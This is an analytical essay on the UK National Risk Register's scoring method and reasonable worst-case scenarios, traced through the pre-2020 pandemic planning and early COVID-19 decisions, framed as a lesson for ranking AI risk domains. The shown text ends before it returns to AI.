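# Reasonable worst-case scenarios in national risk registers and what they teach about ranking AI risk domains

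## How the UK register scores a national risk

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies that could do the most harm to a country, with an official judgement of how likely and how damaging each would be. The UK has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008, mainly for businesses, charities and others who have to plan for emergencies. The NRR is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which the government merged in 2019 with an older National Risk Assessment. Since 2023 officials have taken the NRR's structure and content directly from the NSRA, leaving out only what they consider too sensitive to publish. The UK Government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026.

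The risks in the UK register differ widely. A river flood ruins homes along a known stretch of water, a pandemic kills people across the whole country for months, and a cyberattack may kill nobody but still shut hospitals and banks. The government has to compare them anyway, because money and staff used to prepare for one are not available for the others. AI assessors are the people in AI companies, public institutes and regulators who decide which dangers of AI to test for and how much effort each gets. They have the same problem with AI risk domains, which are classes of harm from AI, each assessed as a unit. These domains include cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and they are about as varied as the risks in the register.

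### From a department to a scenario

UK officials assess all 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios in the current register on standard scales, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The department or agency responsible for each risk writes the scenario, gathers the evidence and estimates the likelihood and impact. The full 2022 assessment drew on 25,000 pieces of data, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023).

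The register leaves out many dangers. The UK Government called the 2019 NSRA "pragmatically selective" in its internal method paper, which the UK COVID-19 Inquiry has since published. A risk had to clear a minimum probability and be serious enough to challenge central government. Where two scenarios would have had much the same consequences, officials tried to keep one that could represent both. The number of entries under a heading therefore doesn't measure how dangerous that subject is.

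The register also leaves out chronic risks, which do damage over years, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance. It covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. The government has analysed chronic risks separately since it dropped them from the NSRA in 2022, and it lists the effects of AI among them.

For each acute risk, the owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The 2026 scenario for river flooding is a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. These scenarios are a basis for planning, and officials repeat in successive editions that they are not predictions of what will most likely happen.

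The UK Government's 2019 paper gives a sensible reason for using the worst case for every risk. If each department could choose its own level of pessimism, the NSRA would compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. Each risk's owner therefore had to produce a "challenging yet plausible" scenario and support it with intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent.

This only partly solves the problem, because the department that owns the risk still has to judge what is "reasonable", and that judgement affects the scores as well as the wording of the scenario. The likelihood score is the chance of the scenario itself, not the chance that a flood or cyberattack of any size will occur. Larger floods are rarer, so a department that describes a larger one gets a higher impact score and a lower likelihood score for the same river. Two departments facing equally dangerous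 risks could therefore place them in different parts of the matrix merely because one treated a more extreme scenario as plausible.

Expert panels are the main check on departments' assessments. The 2019 paper lists ten review groups, including ones for cyber, human welfare, essential services and behavioural science, which review risks that cut across several departments. In 2023 officials described thematic impact review groups, with members from inside and outside government, whose job was to add or correct information, point out uncertainty and resolve inconsistent impact scores. For 2026 the UK Government mentions panels from industry, local bodies, charities and academia, and hopes that the mixture will prevent groupthink. In all three accounts the experts challenge and advise, while the department that owns the risk remains responsible for the assessment. That department generally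 leads the planning too, and the UK Government's resilience action plan describes a lead department for every risk in the NSRA.

### The likelihood score

Both scores run from 1 to 5. The table shows the two scales side by side, but a risk can score 4 on one and 1 on the other. The impact columns give examples from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*.

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
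|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The percentage is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for non-malicious risks (accidents, weather, disease) and two years for malicious ones, because threats from people change faster. The owner of a non-malicious risk estimates this chance from data, models and expert analysis. For a malicious risk, the owner weighs the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then converts the result to a percentage using the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's yardstick, which matches standard phrases to probability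 ranges.

The upper limit of each likelihood band is five times that of the band below. Officials chose this scale to fit very rare and fairly common events on one chart, and it does that well, but it is coarse. The top band runs from a one-in-four chance to near certainty. The labels can also confuse readers. On the intelligence yardstick, a 5–25% chance is "highly unlikely". In its 2026 guide, the government calls the same band "High" when it scores a future pandemic, because almost everything else in the register is rarer.

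The two time periods cause a less obvious problem. An attack with a 5% chance of happening in two years has about a 12% chance over five years, if the yearly rate stays steady. An accident with a 5% chance over five years gets the same likelihood score, though the attack is more than twice as likely over that period. Comparing malicious with non-malicious risks is much of the point of having a single matrix, but readers have to make this correction themselves.

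### Seven dimensions and one impact score

Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour and outrage, security, the environment, and international relations. Most have several measurable indicators. Human welfare, for instance, includes deaths, casualties and people needing shelter. After COVID-19, officials added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services. Assessors score each dimension from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and they look mainly at harm within the UK even when the event happens abroad.

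The bands contain value judgements that are easy to miss. From one score to the next, the number of deaths rises fivefold, while the economic cost rises tenfold. Score 1 begins at one death or about a million pounds. Score 4 begins at 201 deaths or a billion pounds, which is roughly five million pounds per death, and at score 5 the figure is about ten million. The amount of money equated with one death therefore rises tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top. Perhaps nobody intended this, and it follows from choosing round numbers for two scales and then treating equal scores as equally bad.

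The government then combines the seven scores into one, but it has published little about how. In the 2023 and 2025 editions, it states only that the scores "are then combined". The 2019 paper mentions an impact assessment tool into which central officials fed each department's data. In the 2026 guide, the UK Government describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. This suggests a method close to taking the worst score, though the wording doesn't specify a formula.

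The choice of rule strongly affects a ranking. In an invented example, risk A scores 5 on one dimension and 1 on the other six, while risk B scores 3 on all seven.

| Rule for combining | Risk A | Risk B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 5 | 3 | A |
| Average the scores | 1.6 | 3 | B |
| Add up the harm behind the scores (each step five times the last) | 3,155 units | 875 units | A |

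Averaging ranks B first because the scores are roughly logarithmic, and averaging them amounts to taking a geometric mean, in which six small numbers pull down one enormous one. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then a risk that is catastrophic in one respect ties with a risk that is catastrophic in all seven.

A change in the 2026 edition gives some indirect evidence about the rule for combining impact scores. Water infrastructure failure was in the lowest impact row, "minor", in the 2023 and 2025 matrices, but is in the highest in 2026. The UK Government attributes the change to further analysis showing much greater effects on essential services. If the tool took a plain average of seven dimensions, a jump from 0 to 5 on one of them would raise the overall score by less than one point. Either other dimensions also rose a lot, which is possible, or the highest-scoring dimension largely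 determines the overall score.

The rule differs even within the UK government. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which protects the public from infectious disease and other health hazards, publishes a sister assessment, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). The HSRA reuses the register's scenario wherever both cover the same risk, but it averages its impact measures, and its top band for deaths begins at 5,001, while the register's begins just above 1,000. An event with 3,000 deaths would score 5 for deaths in the register and 4 in the HSRA. UKHSA acknowledges small differences in final scores for identical scenarios.

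Officials attach a confidence rating to each score. The register's individual entries show this rating as lines extending from the plotted dot, which indicate how far the true position might be from the printed one. The summary matrix, which most people will look at, omits the lines and shows each risk as a number in a box. For the most sensitive subjects, such as attacks on infrastructure, the UK Government's 2025 edition groups several scenarios and plots the average of their scores, so the worst scenario in a group may be a good deal worse than the group's plotted position suggests.

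### Sizing a capability and ranking a risk

The scenarios' stated purpose is to support proportionate planning, above all for consequences that many emergencies share. Floods, attacks and epidemics can all produce mass casualties, and many different failures can cut off power or water. The government therefore builds general capabilities, such as national stockpiles and expert response teams, that it expects to use whatever the cause. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. According to the resulting report, *Building resilience*, departments and local resilience forums (which bring together emergency services and other responders in each area) base their response plans and capabilities on the NSRA's scenarios.

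A worst case suits this job. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst plausible heatwave would require 3,000 extra hospital beds, the worst attack 1,000 and the worst flood 500. A reserve of 3,000 beds covers any one of them. The planner needs only the largest figure and, once all three scenarios have been judged plausible, hardly needs to know which is most likely.

Ranking asks where the next pound or the next member of staff would do most good, and one bad scenario cannot settle that. A natural starting point is expected harm, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

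expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

The matrix includes only one term of this sum. Suppose two risks each have a 5% chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. The first can cause no other harm, so its expected harm is 50 deaths. The second also has a 50% chance of a lesser event that kills 200, so its expected harm is 150 deaths. Both have the same reasonable worst-case scenario and would go in the same box, so a ranking that ignores the other terms can be wrong. Expected harm alone does not settle a ranking either, since a large danger that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one that is cheap to prevent.

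In practice the government uses the matrix for both jobs. Under the UK Government's 2019 paper, planners divide the matrix into red, amber, yellow and green risks, make specific plans for the red ones and usually rely on generic planning for the rest. In 2026 the government told businesses and resilience practitioners that its common scales let them "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". The impact score also affects how the government manages a risk. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government reported that the Cabinet Office co-chairs catastrophic risk boards with the lead departments and has written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk. A risk whose impact score rises from 4 to 5 can therefore get a good deal of senior attention, and whether it rises depends partly on the unpublished rule for combining seven scores.

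A risk ranking that suits a country may not suit an organisation within it. In March 2026 the board of NHS England, which runs the health service in England, asked how its preparedness work matched its own risk registers, since cyber risk appeared on its strategic register and pandemic risk did not. NHS England's *Risk management* records the reply that the national register covers the whole country, while the organisation's registers cover the organisation. That is a fair reply, and it is also a reason to be cautious about copying a ranking from one register to another.

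### Pandemic and power failure on the 2026 matrix

The UK register gives pandemic (risk 56) an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, which means a 5–25% chance within five years. Since 2022 the scenario has been a general pandemic rather than specifically influenza, and in it up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives the 2025 register's figures for such an outbreak as 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 dead if nobody acts to reduce the harm.

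The power scenario is a total failure of the national electricity network. Everyone without a backup generator loses power at once and without warning, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications rapidly follow. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted in its account of an earlier edition that Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, so officials had no domestic cases to count and pointed instead to a 2019 failure in Argentina and Uruguay. For 2026 they have also drawn on the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal. The impact score is 5, the same as for the pandemic. The government describes the likelihood as low and places it in a lower band than the pandemic's. The power scenario's band was 1–5% in the 2023 and 2025 editions.

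The pandemic ranks above the power failure, which few people would dispute, but the size of the gap is unclear. If we take the 1–5% band for the power failure, the pandemic could be anywhere from about equally likely to 25 times as likely, depending on where in its band each risk falls. Both risks have the same impact score, although the top band for deaths begins just above 1,000 and the pandemic scenario has 840,000. Multiplying 840,000 deaths by a chance of 5–25% gives between 42,000 and 210,000 expected deaths over five years. An event with 1,001 deaths and a 5% chance would contribute about 50, yet it could be in the next box. These estimates are crude because they count only deaths and assume that nobody responds to the pandemic, but the difference is far too large for refinement to remove.

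The tie does not hinder planning. The UK Government advises firms to prepare for a pandemic by reviewing how they would cope with prolonged staff absence, and for a power failure by checking that critical sites have working generators. Someone deciding how many generators a hospital needs should use the power scenario, and the pandemic's higher place on the matrix does not help with that decision.

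Officials disagree about whether an unknown pathogen can be scored. The 2026 register gives the 5–25% band and the catastrophic rating to future pandemics, including "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. A month earlier, UKHSA had published an assessment using much the same method, but had decided that the method was not appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. Its analysts scored influenza and a novel coronavirus instead, and expected that any disease X would resemble one of the scenarios they had already written.

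## The UK's pandemic scenarios before 2020

Officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the UK in every assessment from the first in 2005 until just before COVID-19. They wrote a single, much smaller scenario for all other new human diseases. The assessments are classified, but in 2023 and 2024 the COVID-19 Inquiry released the disease entries for 2014, 2016 and 2019. These entries show how officials arrived at the figures for both scenarios.

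### Swine flu and the word "reasonable"

In 2009 the public saw worst-case figures for a pandemic that was already under way. Health officials confirmed the first two UK cases of swine flu, a new strain of influenza, on 27 April. The national planning framework had a worst case of 750,000 additional deaths, which planners had chosen before they knew anything about the virus. As officials learned more, they lowered the worst case to 65,000 deaths in July, 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Swine flu killed 457 people in the UK and made about 800,000 ill, according to Williams (2010) in the magazine *Public Finance*.

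The July figure was about 140 times the number of people who died, but that does not prove it was wrong. A worst case should exceed what happens nearly every time, so we cannot tell from one mild pandemic whether a worst case was well judged or inflated. We could tell from a long series of pandemics, but influenza pandemics in the last century came 11 to 39 years apart, so planners will never have many results to check against.

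The government commissioned a review from Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales. In *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, Hine (2010) called the response proportionate and effective but worried that people could mistake reasonable worst-case scenarios for predictions. She did not say what figure should replace 750,000, but recommended that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser convene a working group to review how planners calculate such scenarios. She also noted that ministers would have to decide whether to pay for coping with the full worst case. According to Williams, swine flu cost the public sector £1.2 billion, more than half of it spent on vaccine contracts, antiviral drugs and equipment in anticipation of a pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, her first as chair of the COVID-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) shared Hine's concern about reasonable worst-case scenarios.

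After the review, the Department of Health wrote the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), in which it explained that many people had taken "reasonable" to mean likely because officials had given them no idea how improbable it was that a pandemic would exceed the scenario. That diagnosis seems right, and it suggests that a death toll should always appear with a probability. The department kept the word "reasonable" but added a reminder that planning assumptions are not predictions. It also conceded that even experts may disagree about what is reasonable, and told planners to prepare for a wide range of scenarios as well as the worst one. Nobody revised the strategy before COVID-19 arrived.

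### Half the population and one in forty

Each assessment between 2014 and 2019 had two scenarios for human infectious disease. The deaths in them were as follows.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease | Main model for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | SARS, 2002–03 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | SARS, with food-borne and insect-borne diseases |
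| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | SARS and MERS |

The influenza figure comes from a short calculation. In the 2014 entry, the Department of Health's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), officials assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people, or one in forty, would die. So

deaths = population × share who fall ill × share of the ill who die.

With a rounded population of 60 million, this gives 750,000 deaths. For 2019 officials kept both percentages but used the 2016 population of 65.6 million, which gives 820,000. The extra 70,000 deaths came from the newer population figure; nobody had concluded that influenza had become more dangerous.

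Officials took the percentages from the influenza pandemics of the 20th century and from mathematical analysis by government advisers. The worst of those pandemics, in 1918, killed 2–3% of the people who fell ill and an estimated 200,000 to 250,000 people in the UK. The worst-case death toll was therefore three to four times that of 1918. Population growth accounts for some of the difference, and most of the rest comes from combining a fatality rate like that of 1918 with a very high rate of illness.

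The Department of Health admitted in 2014 that combining the two high figures could mislead, since they were relatively unlikely to occur together. On the advice of a modelling group, it still recommended planning nationally for 750,000 deaths. It told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 deaths across the UK in 15 weeks, or about 3,000 in an area of 700,000 people. The same risk therefore had different worst cases for national and local planners. Officials also wrote that a pandemic could be much worse than the reasonable worst case, because they knew of no rule that an easily spread virus must be mild.

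For 2019, officials worked out some alternatives to the main scenario. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024) gives a toll of 3.28 million if 10% of the sick die, and 328,000 if antiviral drugs cut the fatality rate to 1%. A third alternative, a moderate pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, has 65,600 deaths, but that number does not follow from its own assumptions. If 32.5% of the population fell ill and 0.2% of them died, the toll would be about 43,000. The higher figure comes from applying 0.2% to the main scenario's 32.8 million sick people. The error is harmless in itself, but it suggests that the alternatives were checked less than the headline number.

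### A new disease modelled on SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease, infected more than 8,000 people around the world in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. In the UK's scenarios, it became the model for every new disease other than influenza, and how this happened is fairly well documented.

The Cabinet Office asked the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens (ACDP), an expert group that advises ministers on infections, to identify infectious disease risks and judge their likelihood and impact. According to the ACDP's annual report (2024), five members drafted three scenarios with some co-opted experts and health department officials. The full committee discussed them on 14 February 2013. In a passage of the *Draft Minutes of the 100th meeting* (ACDP, 2013) that Hallett quotes, the committee called the event in the respiratory scenario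 "likely" and "probable", but added that beyond it "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested".

A year later, officials had scored the scenario 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood. In the 2014 entry in the Department of Health's *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024), returning travellers bring the infection into the UK, their families and close contacts catch it, and it spreads to hospital staff. There are 2,000 casualties and, at a fatality rate of up to 10%, at most 200 deaths. Officials wrote that the committee had endorsed the figures, which may well be accurate for SARS. But the committee's reservation was about everything other than the event it had described, and a risk matrix has no place to record that kind of reservation.

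A worst case of 200 deaths was not complacent for SARS. The UK had no confirmed cases in 2003, and 2,000 cases would have been about a quarter of the world total. But the entry's title also covered diseases that nobody had yet seen, and for a category that broad the scores look odd. An influenza pandemic that killed 750,000 people got a higher likelihood score than a new disease of any other kind that killed 200.

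In 2016 officials widened the second scenario without changing its character. The Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2024) gives a range of 101 to 1,000 deaths, which covers 200 deaths from SARS, 200 to 300 from a disease spread by insects and about 50 from a food-borne one. Officials had low confidence in the assessment and wrote that the disease was unlikely to spread widely in the UK. In a later passage on the country's vulnerability, they acknowledged that an infection passed on by breathing could spread widely, as influenza does. The Cabinet Office summary sheet for the same risk includes the statement that wide spread was unlikely but omits the later warning, so a minister who read only the summary would not have known about that warning.

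The 2016 entry also has an upper range, which covers a worse but less likely scenario than the main one. Officials chose the Black Death for this, which killed about 60% of Europe's population in the 14th century. They had no scenario between an outbreak that killed at most 1,000 people and one that killed most of the country.

For the next edition, officials based their scenario on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. The Department of Health's draft *Cross Government Risk Assessment 2018 (Emerging Infectious Diseases)* (2018) uses a 2015 outbreak in South Korea as its model. One traveller set off 186 cases there, and 38 people died, mostly after infections in hospitals. The draft also mentions HIV as an infection that had emerged in recent decades. About 89,400 people in the UK were living with HIV in 2016, more than forty times the casualties in the scenario,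 but HIV took decades to reach that number and is better described as a chronic risk than an acute one.

The final version, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2023), describes "an emerging respiratory coronavirus infection" and allows that it might cause a global outbreak, as SARS had. It uses the 2014 figures of 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. These imply a fatality rate of about 10%, but the same entry gives a rate of about 35% for MERS. Officials appear to have changed the disease and kept the old figures.

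### The gap between the two scenarios

This system used an influenza scenario to represent every pandemic and a SARS-like outbreak to represent every new disease other than influenza. Neither scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. Hallett called this omission a fundamental error by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that ran the assessments.

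The two scenarios also assumed different responses, so comparing 820,000 deaths with 200 is misleading. The influenza scenario left out anything the government might do. In the other scenario, hospital staff noticed a cluster of cases, and infection control and contact tracing stopped the outbreak. Each assumption had some basis. Influenza symptoms appear within one to three days of infection, and the health department expected local measures to have little effect on its spread, whereas SARS had been containable. But officials had not considered what a new disease would do if it escaped the first round of contact tracing.

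This had practical effects, because departments prepared for the scenarios they had. In the 2019 entries, the Department of Health and Social Care listed the capabilities the country would need for each scenario. For influenza, it listed surveillance, scientific advice, stockpiles, public communication, and plans for excess deaths, surges of patients and absent staff. For the emerging disease, it listed surveillance, contact tracers, quarantine facilities, isolation units, and protective equipment with staff trained to use it. A coronavirus pandemic would call for the contact tracing and quarantine on the second list, but with patient numbers closer to those in the influenza scenario.

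Preparing for the largest requirement in any scenario works well for hospital beds but poorly for contact tracers. The influenza list does not include contact tracers, so the largest requirement for them came from the scenario of an outbreak with 2,000 patients. Even that would have been demanding to meet, because in 2014 the Department of Health expected 100 contacts to follow up for each confirmed case, or 200,000 people if all 2,000 patients were confirmed cases.

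The UK's stockpiles closely followed its influenza scenario. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) describes plans to hold enough antiviral drugs to treat 50% of the population, the share that falls ill in the scenario. The country also had a contract for influenza vaccine that it could trigger when a pandemic threatened. For a new disease other than influenza, the 2018 draft warned that a vaccine was unlikely to exist and that existing drugs might not work. The 2015 register also gave a lower death toll for such a disease than the classified entry, about 100 instead of 200, and described the chance of a new disease spreading to the UK as low.

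The main rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus in 2016, was also for influenza. According to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, participants faced a pandemic that affected up to half the population and could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the response, when the influenza scenario reaches its peak, so participants could not practise the decisions about borders, testing and quarantine that officials must make in the first weeks.

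The influenza ranking also affected which risks ministers heard about. Oliver Letwin and a fellow minister reviewed the resilience of key sectors in the years after swine flu. They chose influenza as the first single risk to examine because of its high rating in the assessment, according to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). According to another paper in the Inquiry's collection, officials were planning for up to 750,000 excess deaths and for 20–40% of workers in sectors including energy, transport and food to be absent at the peak. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in 2018, his officials told him that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year.

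### The missing SARS plan

Between 2008 and 2019, officials also wrote repeatedly in the assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, and that this plan would be the basis for handling any future outbreak. The UK government said publicly in 2015 that its SARS and influenza plans would provide the basis for dealing with any emerging infectious disease.

The Inquiry asked for the plan, but the government did not produce one for SARS, MERS or any similar disease. Hallett was not satisfied that such plans had ever existed. The Inquiry did receive two narrower documents. One was an interim SARS plan that the Health Protection Agency, then the national public health body, wrote in December 2003 for its own part of the response. The other was an interim MERS plan from 2014, which the agency's successor, Public Health England, described as for internal use only.

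The missing plan may have existed at some point, since the 2003 plan was meant to be used alongside SARS plans from the health departments and the NHS. But a plan that the department could not find for a public inquiry would hardly have guided anyone in January 2020. The expert groups that reviewed the assessments concentrated on the evidence for likelihood and impact. To discover the problem, someone would have had to ask to read the plan itself, and apparently nobody did in eleven years.

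A third scenario, for a coronavirus pandemic, might not have been enough. Each edition had included a SARS scenario, but this had not led to a national plan for SARS.

### The case for putting influenza first

The planners had good reason to rank influenza above other diseases. It had caused four pandemics in about a hundred years, including one that killed at least 200,000 people in the UK. No coronavirus had caused comparable harm in that time. SARS ended after about 8,000 cases, and MERS caused about 2,100 recorded cases in the five years to November 2017, most of them in the Middle East. Hallett accepts that experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health, and that it still is. She also thought it rational to have scenarios for both an influenza pandemic and a smaller outbreak like SARS. But she objected to having only those two, and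 recommended that the government stop relying on single scenarios.

Planners also expected to adapt their influenza plans. The 2011 strategy says the plans could be used for another infectious disease such as SARS, an idea that people in the field summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Some of the preparation carries over, such as arrangements for absent staff, crowded hospitals and large numbers of bodies. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that it had been right to worry about influenza, but that influenza was an imperfect model for COVID-19. The planners' argument is much stronger for the consequences of a pandemic, which many diseases share, than for the ways of stopping one, which depend on how the disease spreads.

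Officials wrote in 2016 that a new respiratory infection could spread widely, in 2018 that a new airborne disease might pass from person to person in a sustained way, and in 2019 that a coronavirus could cause a global outbreak. They never developed any of these possibilities into a scenario with a death toll and a list of what the response would need. Several government bodies, including the Department of Health and Social Care, later described COVID-19 to the Inquiry as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it, but their own papers make this hard to accept.

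## How worst-case figures were used during COVID-19

When a new coronavirus began to spread from Wuhan, China, in January 2020, UK officials had one scenario for a coronavirus, with 200 deaths, and one for pandemic influenza, with 820,000. They based their planning on the influenza scenario. In late January, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the expert panel that advises ministers in a crisis, described the reasonable worst case as similar to an influenza pandemic with no vaccine or specific treatment, according to PoliticsHome (2023). Ministers therefore had a worst-case estimate of hundreds of thousands of deaths almost from the start, but they were slow to act on it, partly because of how officials presented it.

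### What ministers saw in February

The worst-case figure kept changing. On 4 February Mark Sedwill, who was both cabinet secretary (the head of the civil service) and national security adviser, complained to the top official at the health department that he had just heard a worst case of 600,000 deaths, twice what he had heard the day before. He wrote that the government had nearly ended up with "stupid decisions being taken in an informal meeting". The message came up in his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose transcript is published as *8 November 2023* (2023). Sedwill could not remember which decisions he had meant. He said that no important decision should have depended on whether the worst case was 300,000, 600,000 or the influenza scenario's 820,000, because any of them would require extraordinary measures. That is right, but nobody was proposing such measures in early February.

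The worst-case death figures changed partly because it was unclear what the fatality rate was a percentage of. On 5 February COBR, the government's emergency committee, heard that the virus killed 2–3%, but the minutes do not record whether this meant everyone infected or only diagnosed cases. If 80% of a population of 65.6 million caught the virus, 2–3% of them would be 1.0 to 1.6 million people. On 27 February SAGE clarified that the 2–3% applied to identified cases and that the rate among all infected people was closer to 1% (*SAGE 11 minutes*, 2020). Its reasonable worst case was now that 80% of the population would be infected and 1% of those would die, or about 520,000 deaths, excluding those caused by overloaded hospitals.

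Officials also told ministers how likely the reasonable worst case was. Sedwill recalled that Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, put the chance at about one in ten around the end of January. By the end of February it was about one in five. At Cabinet on 6 February the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, warned that the economic damage in a crisis often came from political overreaction. Sedwill thought the scientific advice that the worst case was very unlikely had shaped ministers' thinking.

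Hallett asked Sedwill why everyone had concentrated on the worst case. If the worst case was 800,000 deaths, she said, a bad one might be 500,000. Sedwill agreed. He said Cabinet briefings had dwelt too much on the reasonable worst case and too little on what experts expected, and that ministers would have reacted differently if they had heard that a quarter as many deaths was much more likely.

Cabinet does not seem to have had a figure for any disaster smaller than the worst case, an omission that could matter a great deal. A 10% chance of 820,000 deaths adds 82,000 to expected deaths. A pandemic a quarter as deadly, with 205,000 deaths, would add another 82,000 if it had a 40% chance of happening, a probability invented here for illustration. According to Markson (2023), in *Sedwill*, the actual toll was more than 230,000 deaths, which is close to the smaller case missing from the briefings.

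By the end of February the one-in-five figure was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the advice. SAGE expected countermeasures to change the timing and shape of the epidemic but not to reduce total infections by much. Hugo Keith, the Inquiry's lead counsel, pointed out how many deaths would follow if 50–80% of the population were infected and 1% of them died. In a population of 65.6 million, that is between 328,000 and 525,000 deaths. On SAGE's assumptions, a pandemic that reached the UK would ordinarily produce something near the worst case. On 28 February the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat told Johnson that a global pandemic looked increasingly likely. If so, the remaining doubt was mostly whether the virus was milder than it seemed.

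Keith argued that Whitty had tried to make this point a month earlier. At COBR on 29 January, Whitty had said that either the virus would stay confined to China or it would spread and the UK would face something like a pandemic. These were the two ways events could go, not worst cases. Sedwill agreed it was a fair summary that the government had fixed on the "reasonable worst case" and its probability instead of on what Whitty thought would happen. He resisted one part of Keith's argument, because the number of deaths would still depend on what the government did and whether it could shield old people, who were at far greater risk.

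Sedwill was looking back almost four years, and because his own performance was in question, he had reason to blame the method rather than himself. But the minutes and messages support most of what he said, and he admitted that he had not questioned the plans closely enough. The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, puts less weight than he did on how the worst case was presented. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, Hallett also blames limited testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, she said all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population might be infected, but she still called February 2020 "a lost month".

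### A scenario, a projection and a forecast

In early March SAGE used its worst-case assumptions to compare strategies, not just to plan hospital and mortuary capacity. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, reconstructed this from the published minutes and drafts. He concluded in *Science and policy in extremis* (2021) that SAGE's major mistake was to rely too heavily on one set of assumptions.

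SAGE made three pessimistic assumptions: that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive during the epidemic, that contact tracing would be useless once the virus was spreading freely, and that restrictions would be imposed once, for 13 to 17 weeks. Together these implied that a strict lockdown would only delay the epidemic until the restrictions ended. The epidemic would then return in the autumn and overlap with the NHS's busiest months. On 5 March SAGE therefore supported isolating infected people and their families, and shielding the vulnerable about two weeks later, but no wider closures.

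Pessimism about vaccines was defensible at the time, although the UK approved one that December. A planner who assumes there will be no vaccine spends money on more beds than necessary, but an adviser who makes the same assumption when comparing strategies may rule out suppressing the virus until a vaccine arrives. SAGE was also not consistently pessimistic. Its 4 March draft assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, while researchers had already published one estimate of 2.7 and another of 4.7 to 6.6.

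The advice changed on 16 March, when SAGE discussed a paper by Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Milder restrictions of the kind SAGE had supported would roughly halve the deaths but still leave demand for critical care beds at least eight times supply. They concluded that suppressing the epidemic was "the only viable strategy at the current time", even if it meant closing schools for about two-thirds of the time until there was a vaccine. Birch thinks the size of the shortage surprised SAGE less than the idea that such long closures were possible. Schools closed on 20 March and a national lockdown began on 23 March.

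Ferguson's 510,000 is almost the same as SAGE's 520,000 from February, but they are different kinds of figure.

| Date | Figure | Kind of figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Pandemic influenza in the NSRA | Planning scenario | 820,000 |
| 27 February 2020 | SAGE's reasonable worst case | Planning scenario | about 520,000 |
| 16 March 2020 | Imperial College, nobody acts | Projection without countermeasures | about 510,000 |
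| 30 July 2020 | Reasonable worst case for the winter | Planning scenario, with countermeasures | 85,000 in nine months |

A planning scenario, like those in the register, is used to decide how much of something to have ready. A projection without countermeasures is a best estimate of what would happen if people carried on as normal, and it is used to show how much there is to gain by acting. It should not come true if the government acts on it. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, taking into account what the government is likely to do, and is the only one of the three that can be judged right or wrong just by waiting to see what happens.

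Ministers had plenty of planning scenarios in February and a projection from mid-March, but little that resembled a forecast. When Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said in March that fewer than 20,000 deaths would be a good outcome, he was expressing a hope, not giving a scenario, projection or forecast.

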